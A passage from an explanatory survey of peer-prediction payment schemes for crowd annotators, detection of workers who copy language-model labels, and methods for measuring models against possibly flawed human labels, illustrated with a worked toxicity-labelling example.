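Gao and colleagues report that the flat-rate scheme worked well over three years in a large class. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed, but they didn't account for annotators coordinating on a signal that takes little effort to observe.

The trusted evaluator can make mistakes, as long as they are independent of the annotators' mistakes. If she is right 80% of the time, a careful reader matches her 77% of the time and a cue follower 56% of the time. The gain from reading falls to 21 cents per check, so she has to check a third of the comments instead of a fifth.

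If the person checking the labels shares the annotators' error, however, more checks make matters worse. Suppose she also follows the swearing cue 90% of the time. She then matches a cue follower 90% of the time and a careful reader only 57.2% of the time, so every check costs the careful reader about 33 cents. This could easily happen with dialect. If she hears ordinary African American English as hostile, the annotators who understand it will lose money.

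Trusted checks also don't encourage annotators to form their own judgements when copying a more accurate source takes less effort. An annotator who is right 80% of the time on her own will match an accurate evaluator more often by copying a language model that is right 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues note that if a signal that took little effort to obtain tracked quality perfectly, no amount of checking would get people to do the work, and the organiser wouldn't want them to. Copying is fine if the requester only wants correct labels, but a requester who wants to know what people think would get the model's answers instead.

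### What people do when paid this way

Few experiments have tested these schemes with people, and the results are mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviewed more than 25 schemes and concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. One reason is that most of the schemes are hard to explain, and people can't respond to incentives they don't understand.

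The clearest failure comes from the first experiment on peer prediction, which Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams published in 2014. According to Lehmann, Mechanical Turk workers repeatedly received one of two signals and chose which one to report, and the researchers showed them what each outcome would pay. The workers soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more. A control group that received flat pay reported more truthfully.

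This shows that people can find and exploit the weakness, but Lehmann points out that the game made it easy, with only four possible outcomes per round and many rounds to learn from. Telling the truth also took no effort, which favoured flat pay, whereas in real labelling an honest person on flat pay may still skim.

Other experiments found no such coordination, including a 2014 study by Faltings, Jurca, Pu and Tran in which uninformative answers did not seem to be a problem. Shnayder and colleagues note that its participants could choose from many answers, which makes it harder to settle on one without talking. Labelling a comment as toxic or not toxic is closer to the two-signal game because there are only two possible answers.

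Some of the apparently positive evidence isn't really about peer prediction. Gao and colleagues list a 2011 study by Shaw and others among those in which people answered truthfully, but Lehmann says that its participants were told that honest answers would earn them the most. Telling people this improved accuracy in that study and several others, though it would presumably work whatever formula the researchers used to calculate the payments. The claim may also be untrue, since honesty pays best only if other people are honest too.

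A few studies get closer to testing the payments themselves. Weaver and Prelec (2013) scored participants with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of other people's answers. Participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. They saw their scores after each answer but were not told that honesty paid best, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented names as they went on. Two further studies, one of peer grading in a real class and one of online workers reporting on themselves, explained the basic features of a related scheme to participants. Both found small but statistically significant improvements in data quality, though it isn't clear that participants understood how the scheme worked.

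The best evidence on effort comes from an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025). Participants had to identify the correct one of two boxes of marbles, and could do an unpaid task to draw a marble from it before answering. Those paid according to other people's answers did more of these tasks than those on flat pay, but fewer than those paid for being right. Participants received a full explanation of the payments, with no hint that honesty was best. However, a very similar scheme made no difference to truthfulness in a separate study.

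The marble experiment had no misleading clue to the right box that everyone could see without effort. It therefore suggests that peer payments can motivate effort when the only useful evidence takes work to get, but it doesn't show what annotators would do if they could all just look for swear words. Lehmann also describes a test by Mandal and others (2020) that combined a version of CA with payments for accuracy in a forecasting task. He gives it little weight, partly because the average forecasts in every group were worse than random guesses.

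## When does scoring annotators against a language model reward the wrong answers?

Checking a comment for swear words takes little effort but gives poor answers. A language model gives much better answers for about the same effort, and annotators who paste a comment into the same chatbot will usually get the same answer. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of information a "cheap signal". Plain correlated agreement (CA) rewards matches on the same comment and subtracts matches across different comments, so it pays annotators well for reporting a cheap signal.

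Suppose half of all comments are toxic and careful annotators are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Under plain CA they earn 0.32 each. A model that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, matches each of them on 74% of comments (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). An annotator who copies the model therefore earns 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24, three quarters of the honest score for almost no work. If every annotator copies it, they agree on everything and earn 0.50 each. Zhang and colleagues designed conditioned CA to remove the reward for copying.

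### How many crowd workers use language models?

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half.

More recent figures depend heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025, with about 50 Americans on each. It flagged participants who admitted using a model or whose copying and pasting suggested it, such as pasting in an answer to every open question. It flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, although everyone had an approval rate above 98%.

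These are suspected users, since nobody knows who really used a model. The method could flag someone who drafted answers in a word processor and would miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answer. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question.

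Researchers have noticed the problem too. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of model use. People who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond, but the others may also have missed it in their own data. (Nine respondents admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.)

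All these figures are for written answers, and we can't assume that the same share of workers copy labels from a model. Xu and Malkin included one multiple-choice question to check participants' understanding of a paragraph. Three current chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected model users did, compared with 91% of everyone else. Perhaps many of the suspected users had a model write their written answers and answered the multiple-choice question carelessly themselves.

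But if workers do copy labels, they are hard to catch, because a copied "toxic" looks like any other, whereas a pasted paragraph may have a recognisable style. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for copying in the pattern of labels across many comments.

### Holding the model's answer fixed

The requester first gets her own labels from a language model. These are Z. Zhang and colleagues write Xᵢ for the judgement that annotator i reaches by reading a comment properly, and Zᵢ for the label she could get from a model instead. With two possible labels, the requester sorts the comments into two piles, those that her model called toxic and those that it called not toxic. She then scores annotators as in plain CA, except that the two different comments compared for the penalty must come from the same pile. Finally, she averages the results within each pile and combines the two averages according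 to how many comments each pile contains. (With more than two labels, she also works out separately for each pile which pairs of labels count as agreement.)

In the example above, 80% of the comments in the "toxic" pile are really toxic, so a careful annotator calls 74% of the pile toxic. Two careful annotators match 82% of the time on the same comment and 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5% of the time on different ones, so each scores the difference, 0.205. A copier calls everything in the pile toxic, so she matches a careful annotator 74% of the time in both comparisons and scores zero.

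The score estimates a form of conditional mutual information, which measures how much two annotators' labels have in common beyond what Z already accounts for:

I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) = Σ_z Pr(z) Σ_{x,x′} | Pr(x, x′ | z) − Pr(x | z) Pr(x′ | z) |

Each difference is zero if, within a pile, knowing one annotator's label doesn't help you guess the other's. The formula gives 0.41 for the two careful annotators. The scheme adds up only the positive differences, which are half of the total, so it gives them 0.205.

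### What the guarantee requires

The copier in this example repeats the requester's labels exactly. A real copier might use a different model or get a different answer from the same one, so Zhang and colleagues need assumptions about how these labels are related. They state two for their strongest result:

- **Assumption 4.1:** once we know Z, an annotator's model label adds almost no information about the truth. In symbols, Pr(Zᵢ, Y | Z) ≈ Pr(Zᵢ | Z) Pr(Y | Z).
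- **Assumption 4.2:** once we know both Y and Z, two annotators' model labels are almost unrelated. In symbols, Pr(Zᵢ, Zⱼ | Y, Z) ≈ Pr(Zᵢ | Y, Z) Pr(Zⱼ | Y, Z).

If both hold, and honest annotators have enough in common beyond Z to outweigh the approximation error, then no way of combining their own judgement with a model's label earns annotators noticeably more than reporting that judgement alone. This includes reading every comment and answering "toxic" if either the annotator's judgement or the model's label is "toxic".

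Few people would cheat by doing more work. Most cheats would read some comments and copy or guess the rest, which Zhang and colleagues call a naive strategy. To rule these out they need only a weaker condition:

**Assumption 4.5:** I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) > max( I(Zᵢ; Zⱼ | Z), I(Zᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) )

Two honest annotators must have more in common, beyond what Z accounts for, than any pair that includes a copier.

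Zhang and colleagues checked these conditions on two sets of labels. One has 3,459 comments labelled for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, apparently from the same collection as the comment about pastors "pushing the shot". The other has 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers, rated by people recruited on Prolific on a five-point scale from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better". They had five models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral) label everything three times.

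The two stronger assumptions generally failed. On the preference data, two sets of GPT-4 labels still scored 0.256 on the formula above after the researchers held a third set fixed, while random answers scored about 0.05. There were exceptions on hatefulness, where some pairs of models scored below 0.01.

When the requester and the copier used the same model, the weaker assumption held with one exception. With GPT-4 on the preference data, two honest annotators scored about 0.225, while two copiers scored 0.256. Annotators would therefore earn more there if everyone copied GPT-4 than if everyone answered honestly, even though the requester had conditioned on GPT-4.

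Conditioning often left much more of the copied information in place when the copier had used a different model from the one conditioned on. A requester who doesn't know which model people are using can compute the score once for each likely model and keep the lowest score. An honest annotator should score well with all of the models, while a copier should score badly with at least one.

### Catching simulated cheaters

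To test detection, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the original workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied a model on everything, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the most common label on 90% of items and guessed on the rest. The table shows the average results when the copiers and the requester both used GPT-4. Each figure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so scoring workers at random would give 0.5.

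| Labels | Simple matching | Dawid-Skene | Plain CA | Conditioned CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred answer | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Conditioning made a large difference on the preference data and very little on the other three datasets. Conditioned CA was also more dependable. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, plain CA scored 0.43 or less on preferences, which is worse than guessing, while the same cutoff for conditioned CA was 0.77.

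The results vary somewhat with the model the copiers use. When the copiers used Mistral, Gemma or Phi, conditioning raised the AUC on toxicity by about 0.1. But the Dawid-Skene method did better on preferences when the copiers used GPT-3.5 (0.96 against 0.91) or Phi (0.97 against 0.93). Labelling half of the items was enough for the requester to beat plain CA in all but one case.

Conditioned CA reached 0.85 with GPT-4 on preferences even though Assumption 4.5 fails there. This is probably because at most a fifth of the simulated annotators were copiers, so the scheme mostly compared a copier with original workers rather than with other copiers. It can therefore be a good way to catch a few cheats but still a risky way to pay a whole crowd, since they might all start copying.

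The test also treats every original worker as honest and doesn't measure whether anyone's labels were correct. If the original workers had all misjudged the same comments, a scheme that paid them for those mistakes would have achieved the same AUC. The results therefore don't address the limitation that Zhang and colleagues raise at the end of their paper, about models that far surpass people.

### When the model already knows the answer

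Suppose the requester's model improves until Z is always the true label. Every comment in the "toxic" pile is then toxic, and a careful annotator calls 90% of them toxic. Two careful annotators match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, whether they label the same comment or different comments from the pile. They earn nothing, like the copiers, because their answers were correlated only through the true label, which Z already contains.

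The result is very different in the shared-cue example, where annotators judge mostly by swear words. Swear words appear in 60% of the comments in the "toxic" pile, and each ordinary annotator calls 58% of the pile toxic. Two of them match 82% of the time on the same comment and 0.58² + 0.42² = 51.3% of the time on different ones, so each scores 0.307, only slightly less than the 0.32 they scored under plain CA. The annotator who ignores swearing and is right 95% of the time matches them 57.2% of the time in both comparisons, so she scores 0. An annotator who always followed the cue would score highest, at 0.384.

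The next table shows the intermediate cases, assuming the model's errors are unrelated to swearing and to the annotators' errors.

| Accuracy of the requester's model | Careful crowd (each 90% right) | Crowd that follows the cue (each 58% right) | One 95% accurate annotator in the crowd that follows the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.072 |
| 80% | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.046 |
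| 90% | 0.115 | 0.312 | 0.026 |
| 95% | 0.061 | 0.310 | 0.014 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.307 | 0 |

If the model is right with probability q, the careful crowd's pay is 0.32 × 4q(1 − q). This pay starts to fall well before the model becomes more accurate than the annotators. When the model is right 80% of the time, annotators who are right 90% of the time lose more than a third of their pay, because the scheme no longer pays them for much of what they correctly noticed.

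The requester could multiply the payments to compensate, but that would also multiply the rewards for following the cue. Small scores are also noisy. Workers in the comment data labelled an average of 73 comments each, and with one penalty comparison per comment, an annotator's score would typically vary by about 0.07 through luck alone. Once the model is right 95% of the time, a careful annotator's expected score is 0.061 and a copier's is 0, so it would be hard to tell them apart.

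Conditioning also makes it harder for a crowd to stop relying on a bad cue. Under plain CA, careful reading starts to score higher once about 43% of annotators read carefully. That threshold rises to about 56% with a model that is right 80% of the time, and to about 70% with one that is right 90% of the time. If the model is always right, careful reading never scores higher, however many annotators do it.

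All this depends on the model not sharing the annotators' mistake. If the requester's model also just flagged swear words, conditioned CA would do what the requester wants. Each pile would contain only comments with swear words or only comments without them. Within a pile, ordinary annotators' labels would match as often on different comments as on the same comment, so they would earn nothing. Two annotators who ignored swearing and were right 95% of the time would earn 0.389 each when paired.

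So a model can be useful here because it makes the same mistakes as the crowd. This may already matter for dialect, since most models that Törnberg tested rated messages in African American English as more toxic. Where annotators share that bias, holding such a model's labels fixed could remove part of the reward they get for it. As models lose the bias, the reward would return unless annotators lost the bias too.

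A requester who already knows about a misleading cue can control for it without a biased model. For example, she could group the comments by whether they contain a swear word and apply the same scoring within each group. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu et al., 2024) describes a similar, earlier scheme by Kong and Schoenebeck that asks people to report both the shortcut and their considered answer, then removes the shortcut's influence. Neither method helps with a cue that nobody has noticed.

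### Why the proof survives

In Zhang and colleagues' causal model, Y affects both the annotators' judgements and the language models' labels. A judgement Xᵢ is related to a model label Zᵢ only through Y, but two model labels can also be related in other ways, for instance because the models learned from similar data. Zhang and colleagues describe no similar extra link between two annotators' judgements. If there is none, their model doesn't cover annotators who share a misleading cue, and conditioning on the truth would give honest annotators no reward rather than reward their errors.

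The stated limitation makes sense only if we add that link. The proofs allow us to do so, because they never require two annotators' judgements to be unrelated once Y is fixed. An example in one of the proofs even has them related. (It also has annotators' judgements depending on model labels once Y is fixed, which the explanation of the diagram rules out.)

With the link added and Z equal to the truth, the main theorem still holds for the crowd that follows the cue. If anyone who copies also uses a perfect model, Assumptions 4.1 and 4.2 both hold, because neither the truth nor a copied label varies within a pile. The theorem then guarantees that annotators can't do better by replacing their judgement with a copied label or mixing the two, but their judgement mostly reflects whether the comment contains a swear word.

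Checking Assumption 4.5 is even less helpful. The condition holds for the crowd that follows the cue, where the left side is 0.61 and the right side is 0, but fails for the careful crowd, which reads the comments, because both sides are 0. A requester who used this check to decide whether to adopt the scheme would approve only the crowd that looks for swear words.

The proof isn't mistaken, but the score can fail on tasks the proof doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues say they are considering tasks where human expertise is the standard or where AI does worse than people. On such tasks, what annotators share beyond a model's answer is presumably human knowledge. But the score can't be used to establish whether a task is one of these, so that has to be tested separately.

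The requester couldn't tell from the labels either because, as before, a perfect model paired with a crowd that follows the cue produces the same data as a model that is right only 60% of the time paired with a careful crowd. The annotators earn 0.307 in both cases.

She could tell which case she is in by getting trusted labels for a few of the comments where all five annotators contradict the model. These make up about 24% of comments in both cases. The annotators are wrong about all of them if they follow the cue, and right about nearly all of them if they are careful. Checking even ten would leave little doubt, as long as the person checking doesn't also judge by swear words.

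Real tasks will fall between these extremes. On the toxicity labels, two workers' answers still scored about 0.2 on the mutual information formula once GPT-4's labels were held fixed. Zhang and colleagues read results like this as evidence that people share something the models don't replicate. That's fair, but we don't know how much of what people share is insight. Nakamura and colleagues found that crowd workers were further from careful coders than recent models were on most of their tasks. The conditions for rewarding error may therefore already exist in places, but they didn't measure whether the workers' leftover agreement was mistaken.

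### When the leftover agreement is what the requester wants

Conditioned CA is easier to defend for personal preferences. If a company asks people which of two chatbot answers they prefer, it may well want to learn about preferences that a model doesn't predict. Perhaps readers dislike gushing praise and the model doesn't predict this. They will then agree with one another in ways that Z doesn't explain, and the company should be glad to pay for that information. Zhang and colleagues give preference ranking as their example of a task where human judgement remains the standard. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the journal version of Veselovsky and colleagues' study, warns that model use may be particularly harmful when researchers want to capture the diversity of people's preferences or opinions.

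The defence is weaker than it looks because the scheme rewards shared tastes. Suppose 80% of a crowd prefer the shorter of two answers and 20% prefer the longer one. Everyone follows their own taste 90% of the time, and the model's choices are unrelated to length. Two people with the same taste score 0.32 on average when paired, while two with opposite tastes score -0.32. Across all pairings, someone in the majority averages 0.192 and someone in the minority averages -0.192. A person who copied the model would average 0, so a sincere person with unusual tastes would score below a cheat, which is a serious problem if the aim is to capture diversity.

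This would be less of a problem if the requester only wanted the most common preference. But if the target is a population's average judgement and Z already predicts it perfectly, the leftover agreement shows only how groups of people differ from that average. This is useful for studying disagreement but doesn't improve the estimate.

Preference labels can also contain plain mistakes. Raters in the preference dataset also scored answers on truthfulness, and several of them could easily believe the same confidently stated falsehood. If the true label is the answer they would choose after checking the facts, paying them for their leftover agreement could reward them for making the same mistake.

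### Newer models and other uses

The five models in these experiments are old. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the three open models are small even by the standards of 2024. Better models could weaken the method's advantage by predicting more of what honest annotators have in common, as in the careful crowd above. They could also increase it, if the requester's labels capture more of what copiers share. There doesn't seem to be a published test of conditioned CA with newer models, so it's unclear which effect is larger.

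Related methods exist for other kinds of answer. Zhang and colleagues tried an informal version on reviews of 500 machine learning papers. They had GPT-4 turn each review into 19 scores, for qualities such as novelty and clarity, and removed the part that resembled a model-written review before comparing reviewers. This detected simulated cheaters better than comparing the reviews directly, but the mathematical guarantees don't apply to this version.

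Lu and colleagues instead rewarded a reviewer according to how much her review helped predict another review beyond what the paper's abstract did. Human reviews scored higher than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. The researchers concede that their work would "largely be superfluous" if models wrote better reviews than people who try hard. The scheme might be worse than superfluous, because it could keep rewarding reviewers for repeating a shared misconception that the abstract didn't account for.

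*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied peer prediction to language models, scoring one model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer. Models' errors are often correlated too, so replacing the annotators with models doesn't eliminate shared errors.

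## How can a model be measured against labels that may be worse than its own?

If the labels are much better than the model, it is sensible to count every disagreement with a gold label as the model's mistake by default. But if the model may be better than the annotators, researchers need either an assumption about how the annotators go wrong or evidence from outside the labels.

### Bounding accuracy with agreement

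Xu and colleagues try to show, without knowing any true labels, that a model beats people. They call a model superhuman if its accuracy is higher than the annotators' average accuracy. They can't observe either number, so they work out the highest accuracy the annotators could have and the lowest the model could have. If the model's minimum is above the annotators' maximum, the model is superhuman.

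The maximum for the annotators is

average annotator accuracy ≤ √(average pairwise agreement)

The proof has three steps:

1. On any item, two annotators who are both right must agree. So they agree at least as often as they are both right.
2. Assume that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. Then the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies.
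3. Average this over all pairs. The average of the products is the square of the average accuracy, so the average accuracy can't exceed the square root of the average agreement.

The average in step 3 includes each annotator paired with herself, and that pair's agreement is always 1. This makes the limit too loose for small groups, so Xu and colleagues also report a version without these pairs. That version is tighter, but they describe it as an approximation.

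The model's minimum accuracy is the share of items on which it matches the aggregated label, such as the majority vote. Xu and colleagues assume that when the aggregated label is wrong, the model gives the true label more often than it gives any particular wrong one. On those items, its correct answers therefore outnumber its matches, which are all mistakes. On the other items, every match is a correct answer, so overall the model is right at least as often as it matches.

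If both assumptions hold, accuracy on an ordinary benchmark understates how good the model is. A model that matches 92% of the gold labels is right at least 92% of the time.

### Counting shapes, sentiment and inference

Xu and colleagues first tried this on tasks with known answers. They generated 100 images of 20 to 40 coloured objects and asked ten Mechanical Turk workers which colour was most common. They used another 100 images to ask about the most common shape. The workers were right 84% of the time on colours and 54% on shapes, where they had five options and the counts were often close.

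Both limits and both assumptions held. On the shapes task, a worker was right 59% of the time when another worker was right, compared with 54% overall. Where the workers' combined answer was wrong, the better of two image models was right 89% of the time and the weaker one 58%. These percentages would fit 17 and 11 out of 19 images, so the weaker model's margin could easily be luck. When it combined enough workers' answers, the method correctly identified the better model as superhuman on both tasks.

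They then turned to language tasks where nobody knows the true labels. The table gives the best model's results on each task. The models date from 2020 or earlier.

| Task | Annotators per item | Upper limit for the average annotator | Best model's match with the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two labels | 3 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| Sentiment, five labels | 3 | 0.790 | 0.591 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | 0.904 | 0.919 |

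A small margin could be due to chance, so Xu and colleagues also calculate how confident we can be in each result, given the assumptions. For the inference model, SemBERT, the confidence was above 99.9%, partly because its test set had 10,000 items. For the sentiment model, StructBERT, it was at most 62%.

The counting tests make the method look safer than it is. The image models learned from computer-generated examples with known answers, so they were unlikely to repeat the workers' miscounts. The sentiment and inference models learned from crowd labels much like those in the test sets, so they could have learned the crowd's systematic errors. If they did, the assumption behind the model's minimum may fail. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions against a small set of true labels where possible, but these two tasks had none.

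The method also has little power on subjective tasks. Suppose five annotators are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, on a task with two labels. They agree 58% of the time, so the upper limit on their accuracy is √((5 + 20 × 0.58)/25) = 81.5%. Their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time, so a model that is right 90% of the time matches it on 77% of items. The model is 20 points better than the average annotator, but the method can't establish that it is better, because 77% is below the upper limit.

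### The limits in the shared-cue example

In the shared-cue example, five annotators judge mostly by swear words and agree 82% of the time. The upper limit on their average accuracy is

√((5 + 20 × 0.82)/25) = 0.925

This is correct but not very informative, because the annotators are actually right 58% of the time. The assumption behind it holds, because when one annotator is right, another is right 84% of the time.

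The word-flagging model is right only 60% of the time, but it matches the majority 99% of the time, so a researcher using this method would certify it as superhuman and at least 99% accurate. The 80% accurate model matches the majority on only 56% of comments, far below 92.5%, so she would conclude nothing about it.

The assumption that a model is usually right where the majority is wrong fails for the word-flagging model. The majority is wrong on about 40% of comments, and the model is right on only 1.3% of these, when it needs to be right on at least half. The better model is right on 80% of them, so its minimum of 56% is valid, though far below its actual accuracy.

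The certificate is true in a narrow sense. The word-flagging model does beat the average annotator, by 60% to 58%, because it follows the cue consistently. But no good model could get the certificate with this crowd's labels. To match the majority more than 92.5% of the time, a model has to repeat most of the majority's mistakes, which limits its accuracy to about 67%.

The method works well with the careful crowd, which produces exactly the same labels. The limit of 0.925 is close to those annotators' real accuracy of 90%, and a perfect model matches their majority 99% of the time. A researcher can't tell from the labels whether a model that scores 0.99 is perfect or a word filter.

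### Could the model replace an annotator?

A more modest question is whether a model is at least as good as hiring one more person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 labelled items:

1. Set aside one annotator. For each item, see whether the model or this annotator is closer to the remaining annotators' labels. Ties count for both.
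2. Compare how often each of them is at least as close as the other. The model gets an allowance because it is cheaper: 0.1 against crowd workers, 0.15 against skilled annotators and 0.2 against experts.
3. Repeat for every annotator. The model passes if it does significantly better than at least half of them, after the allowance and a correction for running several tests.

They tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. For nine of the datasets, at least one model passed the test with a suitable prompt. Results often varied between parts of a task. On photographs of skin lesions, for example, all the models passed for colour features but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders.

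Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible model on this test would give the majority vote on every categorical item and the annotators' average on every numerical rating. So a model can beat each individual annotator but can't gain anything by being right when most of them are wrong. This suits a task where the true label is what people think on average, but it sets the wrong goal for a task where they can all be mistaken.

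For example, Calderon and colleagues found that no model passed on ratings of machine-written summaries until they put four examples with human ratings in the prompt, after which two models passed. They credit the examples with bringing the models' scores closer to the distribution of human scores. The test can't show whether the models became better judges of summaries or just learned how these particular annotators use a five-point scale.

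The same group has since developed a version for crowdsourcing, where different people label different items. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) take three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if they can be confident that disagreement hasn't risen by more than 10%. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, though not every model could handle every kind. With the best prompt for each model, 95 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but no model passed on the datasets about persuasion and loneliness.

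Omar and colleagues could compare passing the test with accuracy on one dataset, a set of small photographs with known contents. The average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that did at least as well passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test finds accurate models when people are mostly right. It doesn't show what happens when most people are wrong about the same items, and Omar and colleagues say the test can't detect errors a model shares with the annotators.

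The next table applies these methods to the shared-cue example. The third column shows the minimum accuracy that Xu and colleagues' method would assign to each model. The fourth shows how often the model is at least as close to the other annotators as the annotator who was set aside. Calderon and colleagues rank models by this rate. The last column shows alpha after the model replaces one of three annotators, whose alpha was 0.64 before the replacement.

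| Model | Right about the true label | Matches the majority of five | At least as close as an annotator | Alpha with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags swear words | 60% | 99% | 99.96% | 0.75 |
| Uses the whole comment | 80% | 56% | 62% | 0.28 |
| Always right | 100% | 60% | 66% | 0.32 |

Only the word-flagging model would pass either replacement test. Both groups warn against relying on the tests when annotators agree poorly, and Omar and colleagues suggest an alpha of at least 0.2. That is a sensible guard against noise, but this crowd's alpha is well above 0.2.

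A model can also pass by siding with the largest group of annotators. Four models passed on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations when Omar and colleagues drew labels from all annotators. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. Testing each group is useful, but it can't reveal an error that all the groups make.

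### Correcting a model with a few human labels

Researchers often want a total or an average rather than a verdict on the model. They can have a model label everything, then use a small human-labelled sample to correct the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. In its simplest form the estimate is

model's average on all items + (human average − model's average on the sample)

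Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments and flags 22% of them as toxic. People then label a random 500 of these comments and flag 30%, while the model flags 22% of the same 500. The researcher adds the 8-point difference to the model's overall rate and reports 30%.

Apart from sampling error, the two model averages cancel out, leaving the human average. The method is attractive when the human labels are right, because even a badly biased model can't bias the result. But if the human average is wrong, the result is wrong by the same amount. If 20% of the comments are really toxic and the annotators wrongly flag many written in dialect, the model's estimate was off by 2 points and the "corrected" one is off by 10.

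The correction also makes the wrong figure, 30%, look more certain. If the people and the model disagree on 12% of comments, the correction narrows the 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 34%, using the 500 human labels alone, to about 27% to 33%. Collecting more human labels would narrow the interval further around 30%.

Related methods estimate a model's error rates and adjust for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this for models that judge other models' answers. It estimates each judge's error rates on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and treats those votes as ground truth. In the shared-cue example, this approach would report each model's rate of agreement with the majority as its accuracy.

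According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing systems either treat the judge model's output as ground truth or apply rules of thumb, such as asking the judge several times. Correcting that output against imperfect human labels is probably better than either approach when the judge is less accurate than the annotators, but it could easily make the results worse when the judge is more accurate.

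A researcher could instead try to remove a known bias from the judge's verdicts. Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, but longer answers may really be better, and the verdicts alone don't show how much of the preference is bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) concludes that the size of the correction is therefore an assumption, and suggests testing it with a few trusted labels for each judge and task. An evaluator who controls how items look can also pair different presentations of the same item to separate the effect of presentation from that of quality. Törnberg's messages in standard English and African American English work similarly.

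Evaluating frontier models is difficult even with perfect human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, using trusted labels to correct the judge's errors cannot cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

A simple case shows why. On a task with two labels, the judge tells us whether the model matches it, and we want to know whether the model is right. The more closely these two things correlate, the more trusted labels the judge can save. With unlimited judge labels and the best possible weighting, the saving is the square of the correlation. If the errors are independent, it comes to:

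| Judge's accuracy | Evaluated model's accuracy | Trusted labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 26% |
| 80% | 95% | 10% |

In the last row, most disagreements between the judge and the model are the judge's mistakes, so they are weak evidence about the model. Cheap judges are therefore least useful for the models that are hardest to evaluate.

### When some texts have no true label

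All the methods described so far assume that each item has a true label. When texts remain ambiguous even under a good codebook, Nakamura and colleagues calculate a range called "ambiguity-aware bounds". They count every ambiguous text as 0 to get the lower end and as 1 to get the upper end.

Suppose 25 of 100 comments are ambiguous, and 30 of the other 75 are toxic. The share of toxic comments is then between 30% and 55%. The width of this range equals the share of ambiguous comments, so it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. If the range for another group of comments is 40% to 65%, the researcher can't say which group is more toxic. Nakamura and colleagues accept that the range may be uninformative when ambiguity is widespread.

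Researchers can use disagreement among several models to estimate how many texts are ambiguous when there are too many to check by hand, such as a million. They then check a random sample themselves and correct the estimate, much as in prediction-powered inference. If the models' disagreement marks 20% of texts as ambiguous, and the sample shows that this is 4 points too low, the corrected estimate is 24% and the range becomes 24 points wide.

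Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever a defensible alternative label can't be ruled out. If the text is clear, this widens the range unnecessarily, but that is better than calling an ambiguous text clear, which makes the range too narrow.

But the basic version also assumes that the labels on clear texts are correct. If 10 of the 75 clear comments contain a coded insult that the codebook counts as toxic and nobody recognised, the range should have been 40% to 65%. The models and the researchers all agreed that these comments were harmless, so nothing marked them as doubtful. The basic bounds account well for honest disagreement but not for shared error. Nakamura and colleagues relax the assumption about clear texts in an extension.

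*What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard* (2026), a working paper by the political scientists James Bisbee and Arthur Spirling, addresses shared error more directly. Nakamura and colleagues group its approach with bounds and sensitivity analyses for non-random measurement error.

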